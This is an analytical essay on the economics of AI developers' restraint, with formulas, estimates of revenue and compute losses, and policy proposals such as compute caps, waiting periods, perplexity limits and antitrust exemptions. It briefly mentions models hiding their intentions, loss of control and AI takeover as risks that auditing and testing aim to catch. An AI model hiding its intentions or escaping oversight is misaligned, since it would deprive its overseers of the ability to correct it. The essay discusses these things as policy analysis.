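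Restraint can set a developer back further if, through the flywheel, it also slows the growth of the developer's compute. Suppose a developer cuts its research share to 10 per cent and worried investors then give it less money, so that its compute doubles every eight months instead of every six. By Gan's equations, it would finish about 14 months behind its rivals instead of 10, and its chance of the prize would be 15 per cent instead of 19.

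But Gan also leaves out the income from serving customers, which could offset some of the losses from restraint. A developer that cuts research from 50 to 10 per cent of its compute has 85 per cent left for customers instead of 45. At a company as short of compute as Anthropic, some of the freed chips could earn money immediately, but in Gan's model they earn nothing. The model therefore omits both a benefit of slowing research and a later loss from falling behind. It also cannot represent a developer that stops selling a lucrative capability, because sales do not enter the developer's payoff.

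The other models have similar gaps. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a more capable firm earns more profit but cannot use that profit to move faster, because every firm has the same top speed. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers pay for compute, but their past sales do not limit how much they can buy. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes customers' payments, but its main model has only one AI developer and no race.

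*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes customers' losses. In Gan's model, a regulator wants a single developer to do more safety research and can take the compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point at which the developer finishes and can give its research chips to customers.

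The better source of compute depends on how many of those chips customers could eventually use. In Gan's main example, the compute should come from customers if they would receive more than 63.5 per cent of the total after the takeoff period. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research. If the developer already uses more than about 64 per cent of its compute for research, cutting research is the better choice. On the accounts described earlier, Anthropic may be above that level.

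Taking compute from customers can lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any model, if they give up about 2.1 months' worth of services, mostly early in the period. In Gan's model, a developer that did this alone would keep its place in the race. In reality, it would have less to sell while its rivals sold as much as before, and the lost revenue could reduce its next order for chips.

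### When does a lead grow?

In an older branch of economics that comes closer to describing the flywheel, economists study whether leading companies invest more than their rivals and pull further ahead. In "Investment and Market Dominance" (2001), Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler argue that leaders might do so mainly because an improvement is worth more to a company that sells more.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit.

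| | Cost per unit | Units sold | Profit | Gain from cutting its cost by another $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $34 | 26 | $676 | $35 |
| Follower | $46 | 14 | $196 | $19 |

The leader gains almost twice as much as the follower from the same improvement, so it is willing to spend more on improving. As it improves, it takes sales from the follower, which then has even less reason to invest. The product need not become more useful as more people adopt it, as it must in Arthur's model.

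"A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly" (1993), by Chris Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers, models two firms that keep competing for the lead, with chance also affecting the gap between them. The gap tends to move in the direction that increases the firms' combined profit, though other forces can outweigh this. In the example above, two firms with equal costs of $40 would earn $800 together, while the unequal firms earn $872. The leader therefore has more to gain from staying ahead than the follower has from catching up, so the gap would tend to grow. If unequal firms fought a price war that lowered their combined profit, the gap would tend to shrink.

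Several conditions therefore favour a growing lead:

- The leader sells more, so it earns more from each improvement.
- The leader's progress makes further investment less worthwhile for the follower.
- A dollar of investment improves the leader's product at least as much as the follower's.

The last condition often fails because a follower can copy what the leader had to discover, and the leader has already made the easiest improvements. Athey and Schmutzler point out that a lead may then stop growing, and that the same can happen when firms are patient enough to invest for distant profits.

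AI developers have met some but not all of these conditions. OpenAI lost its large revenue lead within months, and Chinese developers have kept fairly close to American ones with far less compute. Both cases suggest that followers have often improved more per dollar than leaders. AI that does research could reverse this if leaders keep their best research tools to themselves.

In these economic models, a lead also grows for a different reason than in the flywheel argument. Leaders invest more because they earn a higher return, and a follower can still fund a profitable project. In the flywheel argument, the follower may have an equally good project but lack the revenue to convince investors. Restraint can therefore start a self-reinforcing decline through the flywheel only if the developer is short of money as well as behind. OpenAI was not yet in that position in 2026, since investors kept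 covering its losses while it trailed Anthropic in revenue.

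## How large could the cost of restraint be?

If a developer like Anthropic permanently gave up 20 per cent of its revenue, it would probably end up about a month and a half behind the frontier, with revenue 29 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. The published models of AI races leave out the flywheel, so these figures come from a simple calculation with three inputs. The evidence on two of those inputs is poor, so the figures are an illustration rather than a forecast.

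### One turn of the flywheel

The inputs are:

- *b*, the percentage by which compute falls when revenue falls by 1 per cent
- *D*, the number of months in which the frontier's compute doubles
- *m*, the proportion of revenue a developer loses for each month of lag

Suppose restraint leaves a developer with a fraction *r* of its former revenue. Its compute falls to *r*^*b* of what it would have been, and the developer then trails the frontier by

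*b* × (*D* / ln 2) × ln(1/*r*) months

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.69. That lag drives away more customers, which starts the next turn. The loop gain is therefore

*g* = *b* × (*D* / ln 2) × *m*

When the gain *g* is below one, the total loss is still the first loss divided by (1 − *g*), but both losses are measured in logarithms, because successive percentage losses cannot be added. Two losses of 50 per cent, for example, leave a quarter of the revenue, not zero.

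If *b* is 0.5 and *D* is 6, giving up 20 per cent of revenue cuts compute by about 11 per cent and initially causes a lag of about 1.0 month. The lag after that depends on *m*.

| Revenue lost per month of lag (*m*) | Loop gain | Final lag | Final loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.2 months | 25% |
| 0.20 | 0.87 | 7 months | 81% |
| 0.25 | 1.08 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

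When the gain is close to one, a small error in any input makes the difference between a bad outcome and an unlimited one.

### What the 2026 evidence implies

The doubling time is the best-measured input. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives a growth rate equivalent to doubling every six months, compared with 7.6 months for OpenAI. The computing capacity of all the world's AI chips doubles every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles more slowly, every nine months, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

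Better methods shorten the lag that a chip shortage causes. By the earlier estimate, each halving of compute then causes a lag of 3.7 months. Six months is a reasonable middle value for *D*, with a range of 3.7 to 9.

The evidence on *b* is much weaker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI therefore had 46 per cent more compute than Anthropic, with 2.8 times the revenue, which implies a *b* of about 0.4. Anthropic's compute expense grew fourfold in a year while its revenue grew almost fifteenfold, which implies 0.5. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years while its run-rate revenue grew tenfold, which implies 1.2.

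These comparisons don't prove that revenue caused the growth in compute, so the true *b* could be lower. It could be close to zero for a company with another source of income. Meta's AI lab, for example, used the equivalent of about a million H100s with hardly any revenue from its models.

A developer's compute also depends less on its revenue when chip supply, rather than money, limits how much it can get. But Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer with more money can therefore bid capacity away from other users, and one with less may lose some.

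Recent events suggest that modestly disappointing growth does not immediately affect a developer's compute. Investors learned in mid-October that Anthropic's growth had slowed, yet its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between its filings of October 26 and November 2, as Rijo reports. The companies may have negotiated that increase earlier, though. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's build-out that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reports growing fear among the boom's lenders. Both can be right, because lenders' doubts affect future contracts first. A middle value of 0.5 for *b*, with a range of 0.2 to 1, allows for both.

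The earlier estimate of *m* was 8 per cent of revenue lost for each month of lag, with a range of 2 to 20 per cent. In Gan's race model, a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize by about 5 per cent when all three developers are level. That figure depends on an assumed speed of racing, and it is weak evidence of how customers would respond to a lag.

The middle values give a loop gain of 0.35. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects a developer that gives up 20 per cent of its revenue.

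| Input changed | Loop gain | Final lag | Final loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 1.5 months | 29% |
| *b* = 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.4 months | 23% |
| *b* = 1 | 0.69 | 6.3 months | 52% |
| *D* = 3.7 | 0.21 | 0.8 months | 25% |
| *D* = 9 | 0.52 | 3.0 months | 37% |
| *m* = 0.02 | 0.09 | 1.1 months | 22% |
| *m* = 0.20 | 0.87 | 7.2 months | 81% |

If each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value and errors in the inputs are independent, the gain has a 90 per cent chance of lying between about 0.08 and 1.5, and about a 12 per cent chance of exceeding one. A self-reinforcing collapse is therefore possible but unlikely for a developer with these middle values, though the 12 per cent is partly a guess because the ranges are.

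A loss of 29 per cent would also be hard to notice in a market growing this fast. You and Bye found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run-rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, a developer that lost 29 per cent of its revenue would reach any given level about two months later than it otherwise would.

### A one-off loss

A temporary loss fades when the gain is below one. Suppose Anthropic's revenue fell by 20 per cent for one quarter and then fully recovered. At the third-quarter pace, the company would lose $3.4 billion. If it took all of this from the $70.7 billion of commitments due over the next 12 months, nearly all of them for compute, it would trail by about 0.4 months during that year. That lag would reduce the following year's revenue by about 3 per cent, and the loss would shrink to about 1 per cent on the next turn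 of the flywheel. In practice, Anthropic would probably cover the $3.4 billion from its reserves and lose no compute.

Delaying a training run affects the models before it affects revenue. By the earlier estimate, a lasting lag of six weeks would cost Anthropic about $7.4 billion a year, but that estimate counted only the first pass through the flywheel. With a gain of 0.35, the lag would eventually grow to about nine weeks and the loss to about $10.6 billion a year.

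### With and without savings

A large reserve temporarily lowers *b*. Anthropic's $81.3 billion listing and the private sale left it with roughly $250 billion in cash, investments and credit. Losing 20 per cent of its revenue would cost it $13.6 billion a year, so it could keep nearly all its compute for a year or two. With *b* at 0.1, the gain is only 0.07 and the final lag is about six days. The protection weakens as the commitments use up the reserve.

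The same company would be in great danger if it had no savings or willing investors. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times its compute expense. If it had to take every lost dollar out of compute, a 1 per cent fall in revenue would cut compute by 1.7 per cent. The gain would be about 1.2, and the company would keep falling behind. If it instead cut all its costs in the same proportion, *b* would be 1 and the gain would be 0.69. With the same models and customers, the company's savings can therefore determine whether a loss stays small or keeps growing.

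OpenAI depends more on investors but less on being ahead. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's 2026 compute budget at about $50 billion, and OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $40 billion on an annualized basis. If investors kept contributing the same number of dollars, *b* would be about 0.8. But about half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, who seem to care little about lag, so *m* would be only about half as large as for a developer that sells to businesses. The gain would be roughly 0.3, or much higher if investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses.

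### A side product or coding

The middle inputs give very different results for a small product and for coding. The table assumes that coding brings in half of the developer's revenue.

| What the developer gives up | First loss | Final lag | Final loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A side product | 3% of revenue | 6 days | 5% |
| Selling coding, while still using it internally | 50% of revenue | 4.6 months | 65% |
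| Coding altogether | 50% of revenue and 5 months of research | 12 months | 81% |

The figures for the side product are probably too high for a developer that is short of chips. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62 per cent of companies using Claude said usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Gemini. If Anthropic dropped a side product, it could sell the freed capacity to these customers and might lose no revenue.

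The figures for coding are probably too low. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. A developer 4.6 months behind would be competing with models that anyone can download. Its customers would have much less reason to pay its prices, so each further month of lag could cost far more than 8 per cent.

The figures in the last row don't level off either. By the earlier estimate, a developer that stopped using AI for coding would fall about five months further behind its rivals every year, and the table includes only the first year. A gain below one limits the damage from a fixed loss, but not when a new loss is added every year.

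### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats all compute alike, although a developer with fewer customers needs fewer chips to serve them. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the cost of serving customers at less than a third of the company's compute bill. If serving customers takes 30 per cent of a developer's compute and a fifth of that work disappears, the developer can move the freed chips to research. Its research compute then falls by about 7 per cent instead of 11, and the first lag is 0.6 months instead of 1.0.

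Rivals can have a larger effect in the other direction, because the customers who leave help pay for the rivals' chips. If OpenAI won all the $13.6 billion that Anthropic gave up, its revenue would rise by about a third. With *b* at 0.5, its compute would rise by 16 per cent, putting it about 1.3 months further ahead. The first gap between the two companies would be about 2.2 months instead of 1.0. That is an upper estimate, since some customers would choose other suppliers or spend less. Rivals might also slow down a little in response to restraint, as they do in some of Gan's cases.

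A single value for *b* also hides possible thresholds in investors' and lenders' confidence. A bank that loses confidence may refuse a loan altogether, leaving the data centre unbuilt. Patience notes that up to $44.6 billion of Anthropic's capacity from the cloud company Nscale depends on financing that is not yet in place, and that unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, another cloud company, yield around 15 per cent. Anthropic may also end a $34.9 billion contract with a third supplier, Lambda, which missed a deadline. With suppliers this fragile, a small loss of revenue might not affect compute, while a slightly larger one could stop several projects at once, and nobody knows where that threshold lies.

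The formula also doesn't specify how long each turn of the flywheel takes. Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so one turn could easily take 18 months. In the first table, the developer with a gain of 1.08 keeps falling further behind, but after four such turns, or six years, it would trail by only about 4.4 months, so it would have plenty of time to reconsider. Returning to the frontier could still be expensive, because building capacity quickly costs more than building it slowly, which *GATE* includes as an adjustment cost.

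Some compute could disappear much sooner. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), either side can give 90 days' notice to end Anthropic's two SpaceX agreements, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other, so all of this capacity could be gone by the end of May. Most of the capacity that could replace it arrives later. Even before the developer lost any compute, departing researchers could add to the lag.

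Faster AI research would further change how much a developer loses through restraint. Cotra argues that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would leave barely enough time for one round of spending revenue on new data centres. Losing research speed today would then matter more than losing revenue, because a one-month lag would represent far more progress than it does now.

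### Which input matters most?

The revenue lost per month of lag affects the gain most. Varying it alone across its range moves the gain from 0.09 to 0.87. Varying only the link between revenue and compute moves the gain from 0.14 to 0.69, and varying only the doubling time moves it from 0.21 to 0.52.

The first and third inputs partly depend on each other. If the frontier's compute doubles more slowly, a month of lag means a smaller difference in quality, so customers should react less to it. It would therefore be better to measure directly how much revenue a developer would lose with half the leader's compute. The middle values imply an immediate loss of about 38 per cent of revenue.

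To measure the effect of lag, researchers would need data on monthly spending by customers who use several developers, matched to the dates when one model overtook another. Ramp and OpenRouter have part of this data, and the developers have more. The most useful cases would be models that became unavailable for reasons unrelated to demand, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did when export controls took them off the market in June 2026. Anthropic's records would show how quickly customers moved their spending to rivals and how many came back, though a short interruption is weaker evidence of how customers would respond to a lag they expected to last.

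Measuring the link between revenue and compute requires different records, which show what a developer planned to order before a revenue surprise and what it ordered afterwards. Anthropic's slow growth in the third quarter was such a surprise. If its next contracts are smaller, shorter or more expensive than the ones it had been negotiating, *b* is probably high. Patience expects the company's first quarterly report to show how much of the roughly $70 billion of compute due within a year is in service, which would at least help distinguish a shortage of money from late construction.

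## What would lower the cost of restraint for every developer at once?

If every frontier developer holds back equally, none falls behind the others. In the previous section's example, a developer that acted alone in giving up 20 per cent of its revenue eventually lost 29 per cent. If a common rule stopped every developer from selling the same products, the loss would stay near 20 per cent, and might be smaller because customers could not switch to a rival that still sold them.

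A rule that applied to every developer would still reduce the whole industry's revenue, and developers would still have to pay for the compute they had contracted to buy. It would also hurt some developers more than others. If the government banned the sale of coding models, for example, Google could use its advertising income to buy the chips that Anthropic could no longer afford. The proposals below act on different parts of the flywheel, so they spread the costs differently.

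### What the White House Accord limits

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

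The Accord covers how companies supervise themselves. It does not cap compute or capabilities, impose a waiting period or stop anyone from selling a dangerous model. Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign it. A developer that turned down revenue would therefore still face rivals that were free to take it. The outside evaluators could help a little, since a company may be more willing to slow down if somebody independent can confirm that its rivals have done so.

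Amodei signed but called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports. The text allows for future "laws or regulations".

### Rules on what anyone may release

Amodei's November proposals would turn some of these promises into law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles:

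1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test these models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
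4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would do the most to protect a cautious developer's revenue. When Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for about four months, nothing prevented a rival from selling an equally dangerous model. Mandatory tests would have made the rival wait too. This would work only if the tests caught the danger and the government treated the companies alike.

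Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process before it blocks a release. In a December 7 post, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translates in full, he argues that an agency with unlimited power over releases can become lenient because nobody makes it explain its approvals. He thinks an agency that has to defend its decisions in court tends to be more rigorous. He admits that this argument looks self-serving, since such a process would also protect Anthropic from arbitrary decisions.

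Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The charge has some basis. Anthropic can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and a rule that slows every developer helps preserve the current ranking, in which Anthropic leads in revenue. Anthropic also drafted federal legislative text, since leaked, that would have overridden state laws. Amodei now says the override was too broad and that he had not read the text himself.

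Amodei also says that he studied the economics of regulatory capture in 2024, while working on California's safety bill SB 1047, and that critics mostly misapply the idea to AI. He says every large AI company intensely disliked that bill, which would be strange if safety rules mainly protected large companies. But a company that disliked SB 1047 could still profit from a different safety bill.

The November plan fits the charge poorly. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. Lawmakers could also exempt developers that use less than a certain amount of compute, so start-ups would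 face the rules only as they approached the frontier.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a Columbia University professor whom Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in each house.

### Moving compute from research to customers

The most detailed proposal acts on the link between compute and better models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, would have developers disclose how they use their compute and then shift most of it away from capability research. They illustrate this with an invented company:

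| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

To make the disclosures, each company would first log every job on its chips, including details such as the user, chip type and hours used. It would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and use both AI and staff to sort the jobs. A job would count as capability research if it improved capabilities at all, even if it also made models safer. This would include running experiments, producing training data, training models and using AI agents for any of these. Customers' conversations would count too if the company trained on them. Finally, the company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

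Larsen and Dean would cap capability research at 15 per cent of compute, slightly below the share in the table. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. The lag formula used earlier gives a similar delay of about 13 months for a developer that cuts research from 64 to 15 per cent of its compute, if compute doubles every six months.

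The cap would delay research but not slow it permanently. Once total compute had grown roughly fourfold, 15 per cent of it would equal the 64 per cent the company used before. Developers would also have a reason to buy more chips, since every 100 new chips would let them use 15 more for capability research. A regulator that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the cap.

This plan could protect revenue because the company can use chips taken from research to serve customers. In the example, the compute available for customers grows 2.7-fold. If the company sold all of it, its revenue would rise as long as its average price fell by less than 63 per cent. The company would already be paying for the chips, so the extra sales would cost it little.

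Many customers want more capacity, including most of the companies in the Futurum survey that use Claude. But every developer would be adding capacity at once, so prices would fall. Judging by Ramp's data from the late summer of 2026, when cheaper tokens barely raised total spending, revenue would probably hold steady or grow slowly. That is still much better for a developer than giving up a product.

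Investors might be less satisfied, because they pay for growth. They could not escape a common rule by moving their money to another American developer, but they could move it out of AI. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's apparently exponential progress depends on an equally rapid increase in investment. If a pause interrupted that increase, progress would depend on the slow improvement of chips, and investment would be hard to restart.

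That argument is more convincing against a complete halt than against a cap, because under a cap developers would keep selling and their models would keep improving. Investors regained confidence within two weeks of the November sell-off, though they faced no new limit on research then. However, Anthropic needs about twice its present revenue to meet its commitments up to 2030. If the cap halted its growth for several years, it could run out of money even if no competitor had overtaken it.

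IFP, an American think tank, proposes that developers shift compute away from automated AI research only if that research crosses a risk threshold. Regulators would specify which kinds of research pose severe risks and set the thresholds. A developer that crossed one would have an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. This avoids giving up benefits before there is a serious danger, but regulators would have to recognise in time that a developer had crossed a threshold.

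### Can anyone check?

Compute is easier to verify than most parts of AI development. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure it, for example by operations per second, memory and chip connections, and that only a few companies have a significant amount.

Verifying what a chip is doing is much harder. A developer could label capability research as safety work, leave some chips out of its logs, or pay a start-up to do the research on rented machines. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capability research precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use the permitted work to improve capabilities substantially.

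An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), mostly avoids the problem. Developers would devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would then not need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a developer would gain little from capability research that its rivals could read.

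Any limit set as a share of compute favours the companies with the most chips. At the end of 2025, a 15 per cent cap on capability research would have left OpenAI the equivalent of about 260,000 H100s for that work, while a start-up with 100,000 chips could have used only 15,000. This is another reason to exempt small developers, although a large company could exploit the exemption by splitting its research among several small ones.

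### Waiting before using the newest model

Under Amodei's fourth principle, a developer that trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version on its own.

This kind of wait barely affects revenue, because the developer can sell the model in the meantime. But a rival could buy access and use the model for its own research, so the rule would have to cover every frontier developer's use of every new model.

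*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model in turn, but it is still short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

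In September Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two". If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, twice the longest that Amodei suggests. Lifland and colleagues propose a wait of perhaps nine months. These figures all come from one group's forecasting model, so they are better for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

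annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how an auditor could enforce such a rule. During training, a developer regularly saves versions of its model, called checkpoints. It would send the auditor a hash of each one, a short code that identifies the exact parameters without revealing them. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The developer could keep training in the meantime. annawang chose this because blocking the next round of training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

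The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for example to let a developer use a repaired model against one that was already causing harm. A developer might evade the rule by claiming that a new model was not substantially more capable than the last, so annawang would penalise developers whose claims turned out to be wrong.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Perplexity equals *e* raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7.0. A model with that perplexity is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Ten times the compute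 would lower Chinchilla's perplexity to about 6.4.

Since the limit would apply to the model itself, a developer could not get around it by buying more chips. All developers would stop at the same level of pretraining, and a company that had held back earlier could catch up with the others. The limit would hurt their revenue less than a full pause would, because they could still improve their models through later stages of training.

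Those later stages are also the main loophole. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Developers could also manipulate the perplexity measure. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

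Researchers would also keep discovering better methods that they could not yet use in a large training run. If a developer broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, progress could suddenly jump. Compute caps create a similar reserve of chips, and waiting periods create a reserve of finished models. Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity limits would help, though less than other proposals.

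### Taxes and shared findings

A tax on compute would reduce how much compute developers could buy with their revenue. A 50 per cent tax on research compute, for example, would reduce the amount a developer could buy with a fixed budget by a third. But a company with large profits from other businesses could afford to pay, so the tax would slow Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google. The government could return the proceeds as subsidies for safety research, which would reduce the damage to developers' finances.

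The tax would also need much the same logs as a compute cap, because taxing all compute would also make serving customers more expensive. A higher price for compute does not always make developers safer, as Jensen and colleagues' race model showed.

Publishing safety findings would directly lower the cost of caution. If one developer found an inexpensive way to detect a model that was hiding its intentions, its rivals could use it without repeating the experiments. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster growth in safety knowledge lets every firm safely advance faster. Publishing capability research would help a developer that had held back catch up, but it would also help less careful developers.

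### Making the race less worth winning

If developers shared profits, coming second would be less costly and they would have less reason to hurry. If the winner in Gan's model put half of its prize into a pool that all three developers divided equally, a head start would be worth half as much. By Gan's calculations, this would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 29.

Profit-sharing would also weaken the flywheel, because a developer that lost customers would receive part of what its rivals earned from them. But there is little to share now, since both Anthropic and OpenAI lost money in the third quarter of 2026. A promise to share enormous future profits might be hard to enforce against a company powerful enough to earn them.

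OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If rivals trusted such promises, each would have less to fear from coming second. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and its investors have put in many billions of dollars hoping it will win.

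### Why developers cannot simply agree

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn agreements to limit output without weighing their benefits, and they could treat a private agreement to withhold models or postpone training the same way.

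Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Agreements about research are risky too. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a federal case over an alleged conspiracy to delay pollution controls. Companies that break antitrust law can be fined $100 million or more, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

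Developers don't need permission to slow down independently, announce that they have done so, publish their safety research or lobby together for a law that would slow them all. But if executives privately agreed to match each other's delays, prosecutors could treat the agreement as a conspiracy.

Governments could make coordination legal in several ways:

- Congress could impose the limit itself. Developers would then be obeying a law, so they would need no agreement.
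- Congress could exempt certain agreements. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson that had fixed prices and pooled their profits. A year later Congress legalised many such arrangements between newspapers.
- The president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.
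- The Justice Department could write that it did not intend to challenge a particular agreement. This would be quicker but would offer less protection, because customers could still sue.

An exemption could make capture worse, since companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting agreements to specific matters such as waiting periods and research compute, having officials attend the meetings, and setting an expiry date.

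### Would China catch up?

American law would not bind Chinese developers, who trail by an estimated three to nine months. If they kept up their pace while American developers lost a year, they could take the lead. Even before that, they could reduce American developers' revenue by narrowing the gap between open-weight and closed models.

But slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei proposes holding them back further with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better security and action against distillation. Mowshowitz supports the three bills that Amodei endorses for this purpose. Whether this would preserve the American lead depends on how much China's progress relies on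 American technology, which nobody has measured well.

Some critics think that domestic rules cannot be enough. Lifland argues that the American lead over China is too short to allow the slowdown needed, so the slowdown must be international. Häggström wants developers to stop altogether. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that a new campaign, Team Human, is also demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. The third step of Amodei's September plan is coordination with China. He has since welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but sets no limits on AI development.

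A complete halt to capability research is simpler to check than a cap. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a temporary halt by requiring developers to use all their compute for customers. Inspectors from another country would still need access to data centres, and both governments would worry about revealing secrets.

One can support a domestic cap and also want a treaty. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to put a more durable agreement in place. The logs and audits they propose could also help with that agreement, because governments cannot enforce a limit on research compute until they know how to measure it.
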